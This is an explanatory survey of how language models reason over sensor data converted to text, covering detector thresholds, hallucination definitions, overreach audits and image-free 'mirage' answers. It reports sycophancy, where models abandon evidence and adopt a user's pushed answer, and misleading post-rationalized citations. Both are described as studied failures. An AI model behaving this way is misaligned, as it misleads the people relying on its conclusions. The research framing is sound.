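# Grounding failures in language models that reason over sensor data described in text

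## How sensor data reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue the text it is given. Engineers now apply these models to measurements of the physical world, such as wrist motion, door activity in a smart home, and traffic around a car. Other software converts the sensor's output into words and numerals. The model works from this text, sometimes with a camera image, and has no direct access to what the sensor measured.

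A model's conclusion is grounded when it depends on the sensor evidence, so that different evidence would have led to a different conclusion. When grounding fails, a model can confidently state something the evidence does not support. The problem arises partly inside the model and partly earlier, when a fact is lost as the sensor data is converted to text.

### Tokens, images and hidden states

A language model receives a prompt, one long string of text that contains the instructions, question and evidence. Software cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a vector, a row of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts every vector based on the others. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and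 Chen, 2026) examines four open models, which have 32 to 40 layers and hidden states of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a score for every token on its list, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A heart rate and a patient's remark both arrive as tokens, and the model distinguishes between them only in ways it learned during training.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text. A separate network, the image encoder, turns each image into vectors, and a connecting layer maps these into the form the language model uses for tokens. *V3LMA* (Lübberstedt, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model whose connecting module produces the same number of tokens for every image, however much is happening in the street.

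Sensor data reaches these models in four main forms: raw numerals, event logs, a perception module's output put into words, and images accompanied by text.

### Raw numerals

The most direct method is to paste the readings into the prompt. Ji, Zheng and Wu (2024), in *HARGPT*, did this with motion sensor data and asked GPT-4 what the wearer was doing. They reported that it beat every conventional classifier they compared it with, on two public datasets. Such a prompt needs to explain the readings, which are otherwise just unlabeled numbers. One prompt in *Large Language Model-Guided Semantic Alignment for Human Activity Recognition* (2024) specifies that the first three columns come from the accelerometer and the last three from the gyroscope, at 50 readings a second.

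Results were much weaker in *LLaSA* (2024), where GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both long superseded, reached F1 scores of only 0.10 to 0.36 on raw motion data. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Models, prompts and datasets differed, so neither finding refutes the other, but numerals are a poor input for two reasons. Tokenisation breaks a number such as 0.2801 into fragments, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models lost the number's magnitude as a result. Raw recordings are also long, and one in the *LLaSA* experiments took up 2,175 tokens.

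Engineers often summarise sensor data before giving it to a language model. *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) divides nine channels of motion data into windows of 200 samples, or 1,800 numbers per window, and gives Llama-3-8B statistical features of the data instead of the raw numbers. Such features can leave out a lot of information. For instance, the mean and standard deviation don't depend on the order of the samples, so they are the same for a recording of a fall followed by stillness and for that recording played backwards.

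Motion data can reach a language model without being converted to text. *Efficient and Adaptive Human Activity Recognition via LLM Backbones* (2026) presents a small network that converts each run of 16 samples directly into one vector for the language model. But such an adapter needs separate training, and people can't read the vectors it produces.

### Event logs

A smart home's event log might contain the line "2024-01-15 07:02:03 M015_Kitchen ON", which means that a motion sensor in the kitchen has switched on. Some systems format such events as labelled fields. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living*, Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues (2024) describe them in sentences instead.

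ADL-LLM, a system by Civitarese and colleagues, converts sensor data into text. It compares a smart plug's continuous power readings with a threshold and keeps only ON or OFF. It converts temperatures into ranges, such as 19–24 °C, and turns each pair of on and off events into a state with a start and an end. The software then cuts the day into windows of 16 or 60 seconds, depending on the dataset, and describes each window using fixed rules: the subject is in the kitchen, opens the fridge door, closes it some seconds later, moves to the living room and sits down on the couch. Each description starts with an approximate time of day, but the software replaces all other clock times with phrases such as "then" and "after 3 seconds", because language models often struggle with arithmetic. Civitarese and colleagues left out acceleration data from the smartwatch because they saw no direct way to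 put it into a sentence. They also dropped dishwashing from the test because it shows mainly in wrist movement.

Converting sensor data to text can also add information that the sensor did not record. When a magnetic sensor registers that the fridge door has opened, the model receives the sentence "the subject opened the fridge". Civitarese and colleagues chose this wording because training text probably contains far more sentences about people than about magnetic sensors. The inference is sound under their assumption that the home has one resident or that the sensors can tell residents apart. If a visitor were present, however, the prompt itself would contain an unsupported conclusion.

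The sentences kept most of the information needed for the task. With no training examples, GPT-3.5 reached an average F1 of 0.80 on one of the two datasets, compared with 0.82 for the best of three neural networks trained on 30 per cent of the data.

### Object lists and captions

A perception module is the software that turns raw signals into objects, labels or measurements. In a car, it detects objects, marks which pixels belong to what, and follows each object from frame to frame (Sathyam and Li, 2025, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*). The module's output is easy to write as a list.

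V3LMA converts London traffic videos into text so that a language model can answer questions about them. One network outlines and tracks the road users, lights and signs, a second corrects their classes, and a third estimates depth from a single camera. The text gives each object's class and its position relative to the car. The system reduces each object's depth values to one number, which is the value at the object's middle pixel according to the main paper, but the mean over the object according to the supplement to *V3LMA* (2025). The depth estimates are relative, so the software scales them against two points on the car's bonnet. It also compares a cropped picture of each traffic sign with a database of British signs and discards any sign whose best match falls below a threshold.

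V3LMA gives the object list to a text-only language model and the video to a vision-language model, then adds the two models' hidden states together in their last layers. Without further training, the combination scored 0.56 on the LingoQA driving questions, where 1 is perfect, against 0.42 for the best single model. The text-only model alone scored 0.29 when given only the question and 0.39 when also given the object list, so the list does carry information about the street.

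Some planners receive judgements instead of positions. In *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026), a predictive model estimates where nearby vehicles will be over the next two seconds for each manoeuvre the car could make. Ordinary code turns these estimates into phrases such as "COLLISION within 1.5 s", and the driving model chooses a manoeuvre based on those phrases.

### An image accompanied by text

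A VLM can take both an image and a text description of a scene as input. DriveVLM, one of the systems that Lübberstedt and colleagues review, first receives the driving video with a request to describe the driving conditions. In a second pass, the same model receives three representations of the scene: the video encoded as image vectors, a detector's written list of objects, and the model's own earlier description. It then describes the objects that matter most.

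The text can supply information that a 2D image lacks, especially distance. It can also contradict the image, and then the model has to favour one or the other. A VLM also may not make good use of a long list of detections. Lübberstedt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which a single VLM could not handle a complicated prompt full of detections, so V3LMA does not give the list to its VLM. Their own baselines only partly support this choice, since both larger VLMs scored slightly higher with the list than without it.

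### What a threshold removes

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a detector processes a frame at dusk and returns a box labeled "pedestrian" with a score of 0.42. The engineers have set the reporting threshold at 0.5, because a lower one would fill the list with lamp posts and shadows, so the filter deletes the box. The program that writes the scene description then receives an empty list, for which its stock phrase is "no pedestrian". No component has malfunctioned, but the description now means "nothing there" instead of "nothing detected above 0.5".

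The language model cannot recover the detector's score of 0.42 from the words "no pedestrian", because it would have received the same words if the score had been 0.02 or if mud had covered the lens. Suppose that 1,000 frames all produce "no pedestrian", and that the highest score was 0.02 in 950 of them and 0.42 in the other 50. If the scores are accurate, 2 per cent of the first group and 42 per cent of the second contain a pedestrian, which makes 19 + 21 = 40 frames. Given these statistics and only the text, a model could do no better than estimate a 4 per cent chance of a pedestrian in every frame, including this one, for which the detector's estimate was 42 per cent. The phrase "one possible pedestrian, score 0.42, below the reporting threshold" would have used a few more tokens and kept the score.

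Checks on the model's confidence do not help much here. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the error enters before any reasoning step, and that a confidence estimate based on the text can be high even when the premise is false.

Information theory has a general statement of the limit, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the state of the world, X the signal and Z the text that software computes from the signal. If the text depends on the world only through the signal, the three form a chain, Y → X → Z, and then

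I(X; Y) ≥ I(Z; Y).

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, text computed from a signal cannot contain more information about the world than the signal did. In the thousand frames above, the scores contain about 0.06 bits of information per frame about whether a pedestrian is present, while the sentence contains none because it never varies.

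The inequality sets an upper limit but does not determine how much information a particular conversion loses, which can be none. It also applies only when the signal is the sole source of information. ADL-LLM, for example, also uses a record of where each sensor is in the home, which the on-and-off stream does not contain.

More important in practice, the data processing inequality does not account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans but are useless until someone decrypts them. That paper treats such cases as invalidating the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that the inequality still holds, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any new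 information. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) proved something similar for classifiers in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*. In an idealised problem with two classes, and for any finite number of training examples, some processing step before classification lowers the error of a practical classifier, although a perfect one would gain nothing.

Language models are far from perfect at reading raw numerals, so a good summary may well serve them better than the full data. Qu and colleagues' planner collided far less often when it was given phrases about consequences than when it was given a plain description of the scene, though the phrases also drew on the other car's target speed, which the plain description lacked. The problem with "no pedestrian" is the particular figure it left out, not its brevity.

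### Who sets the weights

Classical sensor fusion, which predates language models, combines readings from imperfect sensors. Engineers decide how much weight to give each source or estimate it from data. Zhang and colleagues list Bayesian fusion, Dempster–Shafer theory (a calculus of partial belief) and trust scores as the usual methods. The weights are in the code, where other engineers can inspect and change them. When a language model combines the readings, the weighting is a by-product of its training.

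In *Using LLMs for Late Multimodal Sensor Fusion for Activity Recognition*, Demirel, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) put captions of a sound recording, labels for the sounds and a motion classifier's guesses into one prompt, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose among twelve activities. With one worked example in the prompt, the model was right 63 per cent of the time with all three sources and 60 per cent with the captions alone, a difference well within the margin of error. In one case it based its whole answer on a false label for animal noises. The motion guesses alone gave 13 per cent, barely above chance. An engineer doing classical fusion would have given that source a very small weight, but the only way to do this in a prompt is to ask the model in words to be sceptical.

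V3LMA combines the hidden states of a text model and a video model using adjustable weights. Its best version gave the text model a weight of 0.9 and the video model 0.1. Its designers chose these values by trial, for the best overall score, and the text model's weight does not fall when the detector is unsure.

A system can weight sensor readings by explicit rules and still use a language model. *SuperSenseDoctor* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home health monitor that measures breathing and heart rate by WiFi and by radar. Every second, each sensor delivers a value with a confidence, a quality flag and a note of its source. If the two sensors agree, fixed rules average their values, weighted by confidence. If only one is reliable, the system uses that one. If two plausible readings conflict, the system keeps both and raises an event. The language model, GPT-5.4, receives this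 structured record but not the raw streams. The average heart-rate error was a little over 4 beats per minute for either sensor alone and 2.0 for the fused estimate. The rules gave the intended result in 23 of 24 conflict cases written by the designers. The test is small, but the design shows that a text record can include how reliable each reading is.

### Why engineers still choose text

How much this matters depends on the use. A setting is safety-critical when a wrong output can injure or kill someone before anyone can realistically correct it. A monitor that uses activity labels to decide whether to alert an ambulance is safety-critical, while a fitness diary that uses the same labels is not. Choosing a manoeuvre every half-second on a motorway is also safety-critical.

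Even there, text has strong practical advantages. Labelled recordings of people's lives at home are intrusive and expensive to collect, and a language model already has a lot of common-sense knowledge about stoves, fridges and dinner time. Text also makes it easier to move a system between installations. Thukral, Dhekane and colleagues (2024), in *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, rewrote sensor events as sentences so that a classifier from one home would work in another with a different floor plan, without retraining. Qu and colleagues chose text partly because it can describe a traffic scene without a fixed layout of features, and partly because it let them use an existing model to make the predictions. V3LMA needed no training, but it scored 0.56, while systems trained on the same kind of questions scored as high as 0.70.

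*Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a survey, lists explanation among the main reasons for linking sensors to language models. The smart-home system in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) produces the activity label and a readable justification from a single prompt. A resident or a doctor can follow such a justification without knowing anything about sensors. However, the justification is based on the same text as the answer, so a planner whose prompt wrongly contained "no pedestrian" can still explain clearly that it kept its speed because the road was free.

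## What makes a conclusion grounded, false or unsupported

A conclusion drawn from sensor data can be false even when the data support it, or unsupported but true. Suppose a pressure sensor under a mattress registers weight all night, and a language model concludes from the log that the resident stayed in bed. The log supports that conclusion, but a heavy suitcase left on the bed while the resident was away would produce the same log, and the conclusion would then be false. On another night the sensor's battery is flat and the log is empty, but the model may still write that the resident stayed in bed. That conclusion is unsupported, even though it will be true on most nights.

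| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The log shows weight all night, and the resident is in bed. | The log shows weight all night, but the weight is a suitcase. |
| **Unsupported** | The log is empty. The model reports that the resident is in bed, which happens to be so. | The log is empty. The model reports that the resident is in bed, but the resident has fallen in the kitchen. |

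An accuracy score counts everything in the "True" column as a success, so it mixes conclusions that the log supports with conclusions that happened to be right. The table also simplifies, because support comes in degrees. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well language models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations fully supported 33.8 to 79.0 per cent of the claims, depending on the model, and for most models the great majority of claims had at least partial support.

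### Support and dependence

A conclusion can be supported by the evidence without being grounded in it, because grounding depends on how the model reached the conclusion. For example, a model might write "the resident stayed in bed" whatever the log contained. On a normal night the statement would be true and the log would support it, but the model would not have based it on the log. To detect this, researchers can change the log and see whether the conclusion changes.

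*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines faithful citation for systems that look up documents and cite them. A citation is faithful if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this down and then cite any document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the answer did not come from the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

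They looked for it by copying a few words of a model's answer into a different document and running the model again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 per cent when it was a relevant document that the model had previously left uncited. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model and added a control without the copied words. They found the effect in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 per cent on a set based on web pages. The two experiments also scored answers differently, so the rate is uncertain, although both found the behaviour. The test doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the altered document contains the copied words and a model that cites it is matching words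 superficially.

Changing the evidence does not always reveal whether a model used it. If a WiFi sensor and a radar both measure 62 beats per minute, deleting the radar reading will not change the model's answer, even if the model used it. Experimenters have to change every reading that bears on the conclusion. An answer can also change because the model relied on irrelevant evidence. Irrelevant background in an image can lead a model to the correct answer, so *Evidence-RL* (2026) separates dependence on the image in general from dependence on the part that matters.

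Correct answers without support are common where researchers have looked for them. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models transcripts of interviews about depression and asked whether each person had a particular symptom, such as disturbed sleep. Depending on the model and the prompt, 69.2 to 96.9 per cent of the correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence in the transcript. Much of this is because the transcripts often didn't contain enough evidence. It was present for 74 per cent of the judgements in one collection of psychiatric interviews but for only 2 per cent in another, much larger one. The figures also depend on a panel of language models, which decided what counted as enough evidence. They show how misleading accuracy can be on such transcripts, but they are not a general rate of unsupported answers.

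Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed the problem more directly in *Composition, Not Conversation*. They split scenes into layers of one object each and showed the layers to vision-language models over several turns. About 39 per cent of the correct answers came before the layer that contained the evidence (in the paper's conclusion, the share is given as nearly three in ten). Counting only the answers that came after the evidence reduced accuracy from 0.420 to 0.270. In a separate test, the models saw the whole scene and had to name the layers that supported their answer. On average, the eleven open models answered correctly 59 per cent of the time, but got both the answer and the layers right only 9 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, scored 88 per cent for answers alone and 47 per cent for both. This test provides weaker evidence, because a model can use the right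 layer and still name the wrong one.

### Six different failures

Researchers often describe quite different faults as poor grounding. Suppose a wristband's software records 4.1 hours of sleep and a language model explains the night's sleep to the wearer.

If the wearer really slept for seven hours and the band was loose, the 4.1 is a perception error. It happened before the language model received anything, and the model can repeat it faithfully. If the model writes "7.1 hours" with 4.1 in its prompt, it is unfaithful to its input. (Faithfulness has a second meaning in the literature, which is whether a model's answer follows from its own stated reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) calls an answer "faithfully wrong" when it follows from reasoning that is itself mistaken.)

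If the model describes three awakenings when the record contains nothing about awakenings, that is a hallucination in the narrow sense, meaning invented content presented as an observation. The extreme case is a mirage, a confident description of an image that the model never received. If the model attributes the short night to stress about an exam, that is epistemic overreach. The wearer may well have been stressed, and the explanation could be entirely true, but the model cannot establish it from a sleep duration.

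Sycophancy is giving way to the user without a good reason. The wearer's account of the night is evidence, so a model that considers it is not necessarily sycophantic. A model is sycophantic if it drops the reading when the wearer only repeats "that can't be right". In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), experimenters argued for a particular different answer to medical exam questions. In all 110 cases where the model gave way at the first push, it switched to that answer.

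A model is poorly calibrated when its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. For example, a model that gives 90 per cent confidence for its conclusion about each of 100 nights, but is right about only 60 of them, is badly calibrated, though this can't be detected from any single night.

One explanation can contain several of these faults, and they need different remedies. A stricter prompt might stop the model from mentioning exam stress, but it would not fix the loose band.

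### Competing definitions of hallucination

"Hallucination" is the most troublesome of these terms because researchers have used it to mean most of the others. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces its history. In early work on machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In research on summaries, it came to mean any passage that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later work on chatbots used it for factually wrong statements, regardless of the source. Surveys now commonly distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several such schemes overlap and that the field has not settled on one.

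Liu and colleagues illustrate the confusion with a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on factual questions would call it correct.

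Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state three things before they use the word "hallucination": the reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model can observe, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. This is an improvement, because two papers that report "fewer hallucinations" may be using different reference worlds. But the definition doesn't cover claims that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it. The claim about exam stress is unknown when checked against the sleep record, so it is not a hallucination. A correct guess from an empty log is not one either, if the reference world is what happened in the bedroom. Liu and colleagues accept this and reserve the term for an inaccurate picture of the world, so these unsupported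 claims need a separate term.

Others define hallucination by its cause. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it as a mismatch between the answer the prompt supports and the answer favoured by common associations in the training text. For example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because short distances and walking appear together in text, although the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek. The prompts contained the necessary facts, so missing information cannot explain these errors, but the experiment does not show directly what happened inside the models.

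Some researchers see hallucination mainly as a calibration problem, in which models guess because their training rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". Liu and colleagues reply that good calibration would prevent false statements without supplying the missing knowledge. A software agent that has missed a button on a web page may correctly report that it is unsure how to proceed but still cannot finish the task.

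### Hard cases

Xu and colleagues describe an interview in which nobody mentions sleep. The model predicts "no sleep disturbance", which matches the participant's questionnaire. This conclusion is true but unsupported, because the transcript would have been the same if the participant had been lying awake every night.

The model might have had some basis for its guess. Suppose it has data showing that 80 per cent of participants report no trouble sleeping. Then "there is an 80 per cent chance that this participant sleeps well" is supported, but "this participant sleeps well" is not. Liu and colleagues similarly warn evaluators against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. The probability is grounded in statistics about the group, not in the interview. A clinician who knows this can ask the participant about sleep, but has no reason to ask if the model says only that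 the participant sleeps well.

A conclusion drawn from a wrong object list is harder to classify. In the earlier example of a frame at dusk, a filter deleted a possible pedestrian with a score of 0.42, and the prompt contained the words "no pedestrian". A language model that concludes that the road is free is faithful to its input, but the detector's output does not support that conclusion. The fault lies in the software that wrote the description. It therefore makes little sense to call a conclusion supported without specifying the evidence. Similarly, the model has not hallucinated if the reference world is the object list, but it has if the reference world is the street and a pedestrian is there.

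In the last case, a van parked at the kerb hides part of the pavement, and a driving model slows down in case someone steps out. If the model reported "there is a pedestrian behind the van", it would be inventing one, but the van's position and ordinary knowledge about streets support "there could be a pedestrian behind the van". That possibility is enough to justify slowing down, because slowing delays the car by a few seconds and a collision could kill someone. The precaution also passes the dependence test, since the model should no longer slow down if the van were gone and the pavement were in full view.

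### Is a true but unsupported conclusion a failure?

In a fitness diary, a lucky guess does little harm. The argument that it is a failure in a safety-critical system runs as follows:

1. In such a system, someone or something acts on a conclusion before anyone can find out whether it is true.
2. At that moment, people and software can check only whether the evidence supports it.
3. When the evidence does not settle the matter, a confident conclusion is right only as often as the state it describes happens to occur in such cases.
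4. That frequency varies from place to place, and the dangerous states are usually the rare ones.
5. Engineers should judge a safety-critical system by the errors that its way of working will produce, including those that have not happened yet.

A true but unsupported conclusion is a sign of a fault that will produce false conclusions elsewhere, so engineers should count it as a failure even when nothing has gone wrong.

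A driving model that ignored its camera and always reported "no pedestrian" would be 96 per cent accurate if 40 of 1,000 frames contained a pedestrian. Outside a school, with pedestrians in 300 of the 1,000 frames, its accuracy would be 70 per cent. The same rule produces the true reports and the false ones, and no single true report reveals the problem. Similarly, Xu and colleagues conclude from their interviews that if a model has only learned that most people in a collection lack a symptom, its accuracy there does not show that it will be accurate for a different population.

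The main objection is that only outcomes matter. A passenger who arrives safely is not harmed by how the car reached its conclusions, and if a poorly grounded system has fewer accidents than a well-grounded one, people should travel in the poorly grounded one. Restricting a model to certified evidence can also make it less accurate. When Teja and colleagues showed the open models only the layers that human annotators had judged sufficient for the answer, mean accuracy fell from 0.604 with the whole scene to 0.455.

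Much of this objection is right. A false conclusion is worse than one that is true by luck, because only the false one can hurt someone, and in the argument above grounding matters only because of its effect on later outcomes. But the objection depends on people knowing the outcomes in advance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in a million decisions, engineers need about three million independent test decisions without a failure, under conditions that resemble actual use. If they can run such tests, the results should count for more than any analysis of grounding. Otherwise, checking whether conclusions follow from the evidence is one of the few ways to find a fault before an accident reveals it.

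### An audit of overreach in personal sensing

Sometimes the true explanation is never known. A phone can record that a student moved very little on a Tuesday, but the reason is usually not in the data, so an evaluator can judge only whether an explanation stays within the evidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out a large audit of this kind in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* and coined the term "epistemic overreach" for explanations that imply more than the sensor evidence can justify.

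The researchers selected 829 anomalous days from three datasets of US college students: StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. A day counted as anomalous if the student's activity, sleep or self-reported mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. Each model received the data for each anomalous day and the two days before it, in three versions. The smallest contained only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as calls, phone use and conversation, and the largest also added context such as location or the academic calendar.

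Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano explained each day from each version, under two prompts. The "open" prompt was to explain what may have contributed to the anomalous day. The "bounded" prompt added four rules: use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that the data cannot show, treat missing values as missing, and separate observations from interpretations. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each of the 14,922 resulting explanations on 16 yes-or-no items, such as whether it named an unsupported cause or inferred a psychological state. The score is the share of items on which the judge found overreach, so 0 is best.

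| Mean score, open → bounded prompt | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three models | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

A score of 0.15 means that an explanation had, on average, a little over two of the 16 faults on the judge's list. Unsupported causes contributed most to the score. Under the open prompt, the judge flagged 30 to 39 per cent of the items about causes, depending on the dataset, and 23 to 26 per cent of those about excessive confidence. It almost never flagged the four items about the order of events. The models generally described the day correctly and then added a reason for it.

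The bounded prompt reduced the average score by 37 to 42 per cent, but most of the improvement came from GPT-5-nano, and Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed on CollegeExperience. The bounded prompt slightly raised Llama-3.2-3B's score in a few conditions where it was already very low. The open prompt also contained gentle reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty, so the experiment did not compare firm rules with no guidance at all.

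One student had barely moved on the target day and had slept for 13.86 hours. Under the bounded prompt, Llama-3.2-3B wrote that the reason could not be determined conclusively, but suggested possible reasons anyway, and scored 0.312. In another case, GPT-5-nano described a student's low activity and long sleep, compared them with the previous days, gave no cause and scored 0. A third record, flagged as a night of poor sleep, contained 25.67 hours of sleep. GPT-5-nano treated the value as an anomaly and proposed causes for it. The judge marked the causes as unsupported, but the rubric has no item for accepting an impossible reading.

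More evidence did not reliably help. Under the open prompt, the average score on StudentLife was 0.170 with the least data and 0.168 with the most. The average fell from 0.164 to 0.125 on GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 on CollegeExperience, but GPT-5-nano's score did not fall on either dataset. Nearly all of the drop on GLOBEM came from Llama-3.2-3B, whose score fell from 0.123 to 0.016. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can support an explanation but can also supply material for a plausible story. A deadline in the calendar makes "stress" sound better informed without showing that the student was stressed. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because an explanation that explains nothing would score 0.

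The standard was strict because the judge was told to ignore all general knowledge, even though both prompts invited speculation by asking what may have contributed to the day. A remark such as "tiredness may have played a part" could therefore count as an unsupported cause, however cautious the wording. Zhu and colleagues defend this by arguing that hedging is not the same as grounding. They are right when nothing in the record favours tiredness over any other cause. The van in the earlier example is different, because it is an observed fact that makes a particular danger more likely. Still, a mild suggestion of tiredness counts as much in the score as an unfounded suggestion of depression if both trigger the same number of items.

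The main weakness is the automated judge. Two of the researchers independently rated 100 explanations and agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. They agreed on 86 per cent of the individual items, but they would have agreed on 79 per cent by chance if each had marked 12 per cent of items at random, which is about the judge's average rate. Their overall scores correlated strongly (0.82), but on a typical explanation they differed by 0.091, more than the average effect of the bounded prompt on any of the datasets. Averaging over thousands of explanations removes this kind of random disagreement, but it would not remove a consistent bias in the judge. The researchers report only their agreement with each other, not with the judge.

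The models were also small, and far less capable than the best systems of late 2026. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often a leading model would draw unsupported conclusions from the same data. Small models still matter in this field because they can run on a phone without sending a person's sleep and location records to a company's servers.

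## Answers that do not depend on the image

The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is a chest X-ray and that it shows a broken bone, probably a rib. A vision-language model has learned from its training text how radiologists describe broken ribs, so it can write a fluent and specific description even without an image. A model's language prior, meaning what it predicts from text alone, can be enough to produce a mirage.

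### Why training leaves the prior in place

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. With the image, the lowest average penalty a model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows both the question and the image. A model that ignores the image can reach H(A | Q). The difference is

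H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

which is the information the image adds to the question. Suppose that 90 per cent of the training questions about fractures have the answer "yes". A model that ignores every image and gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent has an average penalty of 0.47 bits, while a perfect reader of X-rays has a penalty of 0. If the answers were evenly divided, the gap would be 1 bit. The easier it is to predict the answers from the questions, the less a model gains in training by using the image.

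Training data contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so training does not determine how the model answers them. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. That image probably contains a finding, because people tend to collect images that show something noteworthy.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that two processes produce mirages. Sometimes the model answers directly from associations in text, and sometimes it forms something like a false image in its hidden states and answers from that. Removing giveaway questions from a test would address only the first process. They offer this distinction as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect.

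Accuracy cannot show whether a model's answers depend on the image, and even an improvement on a visual test can mislead. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on geometry problems with a grey canvas in place of every figure. When they tested it with the real figures, its accuracy had risen by 12.5 percentage points, about half the 23.8-point gain from training with the figures.

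### Removing the image and swapping it

The simplest way to check whether answers depend on the image is to remove it. If a model still answers most questions correctly, it does not need the images for most of them. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on what the model answers by default.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using yes-or-no questions about findings such as pneumonia. They replaced the radiographs with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that did use radiographs then answered "no" whenever they answered, so they kept only the correct answers that were "no", between 25 and 41 per cent of the total. One of the three, Qwen3-VL-32B, kept 64 per cent when it received no image at all, because it then said "yes" to some questions. These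 percentages depend on the default answer and how many questions it fits. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the original image, since it may have read the image correctly and also guessed correctly without it.

Swapping images avoids the problem of the default answer. The experimenter replaces the radiograph with one from another patient, for whom the finding has the opposite label (present or absent). The question and the prior stay the same, so if the answers follow the label, they must depend on the image. As a control, the experimenter also swaps in a radiograph with the same label to see how often answers change just because the picture is different.

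The swap test does not show which part of the image affected the answer. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), a history of the problem, mentions models that detected a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it. Such a model could pass the swap test. If the answer stays the same after an opposite-label swap, the model may have ignored the new radiograph or misread it.

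Researchers who generate their own images can change a single fact in them. Ye and colleagues drew scenes of labelled points and asked for details such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In one pair of scenes, that point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1) and everything else stays in place. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both scenes, so a model that ignores the image, and therefore gives the same answer twice, scores zero.

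### Questions about images that do not exist

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a study from Stanford University, describes the most widely discussed removal experiment. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to leading models without any images. The collection, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories and includes the fracture question. GPT-5 judged the responses, and any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

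The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all now superseded. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

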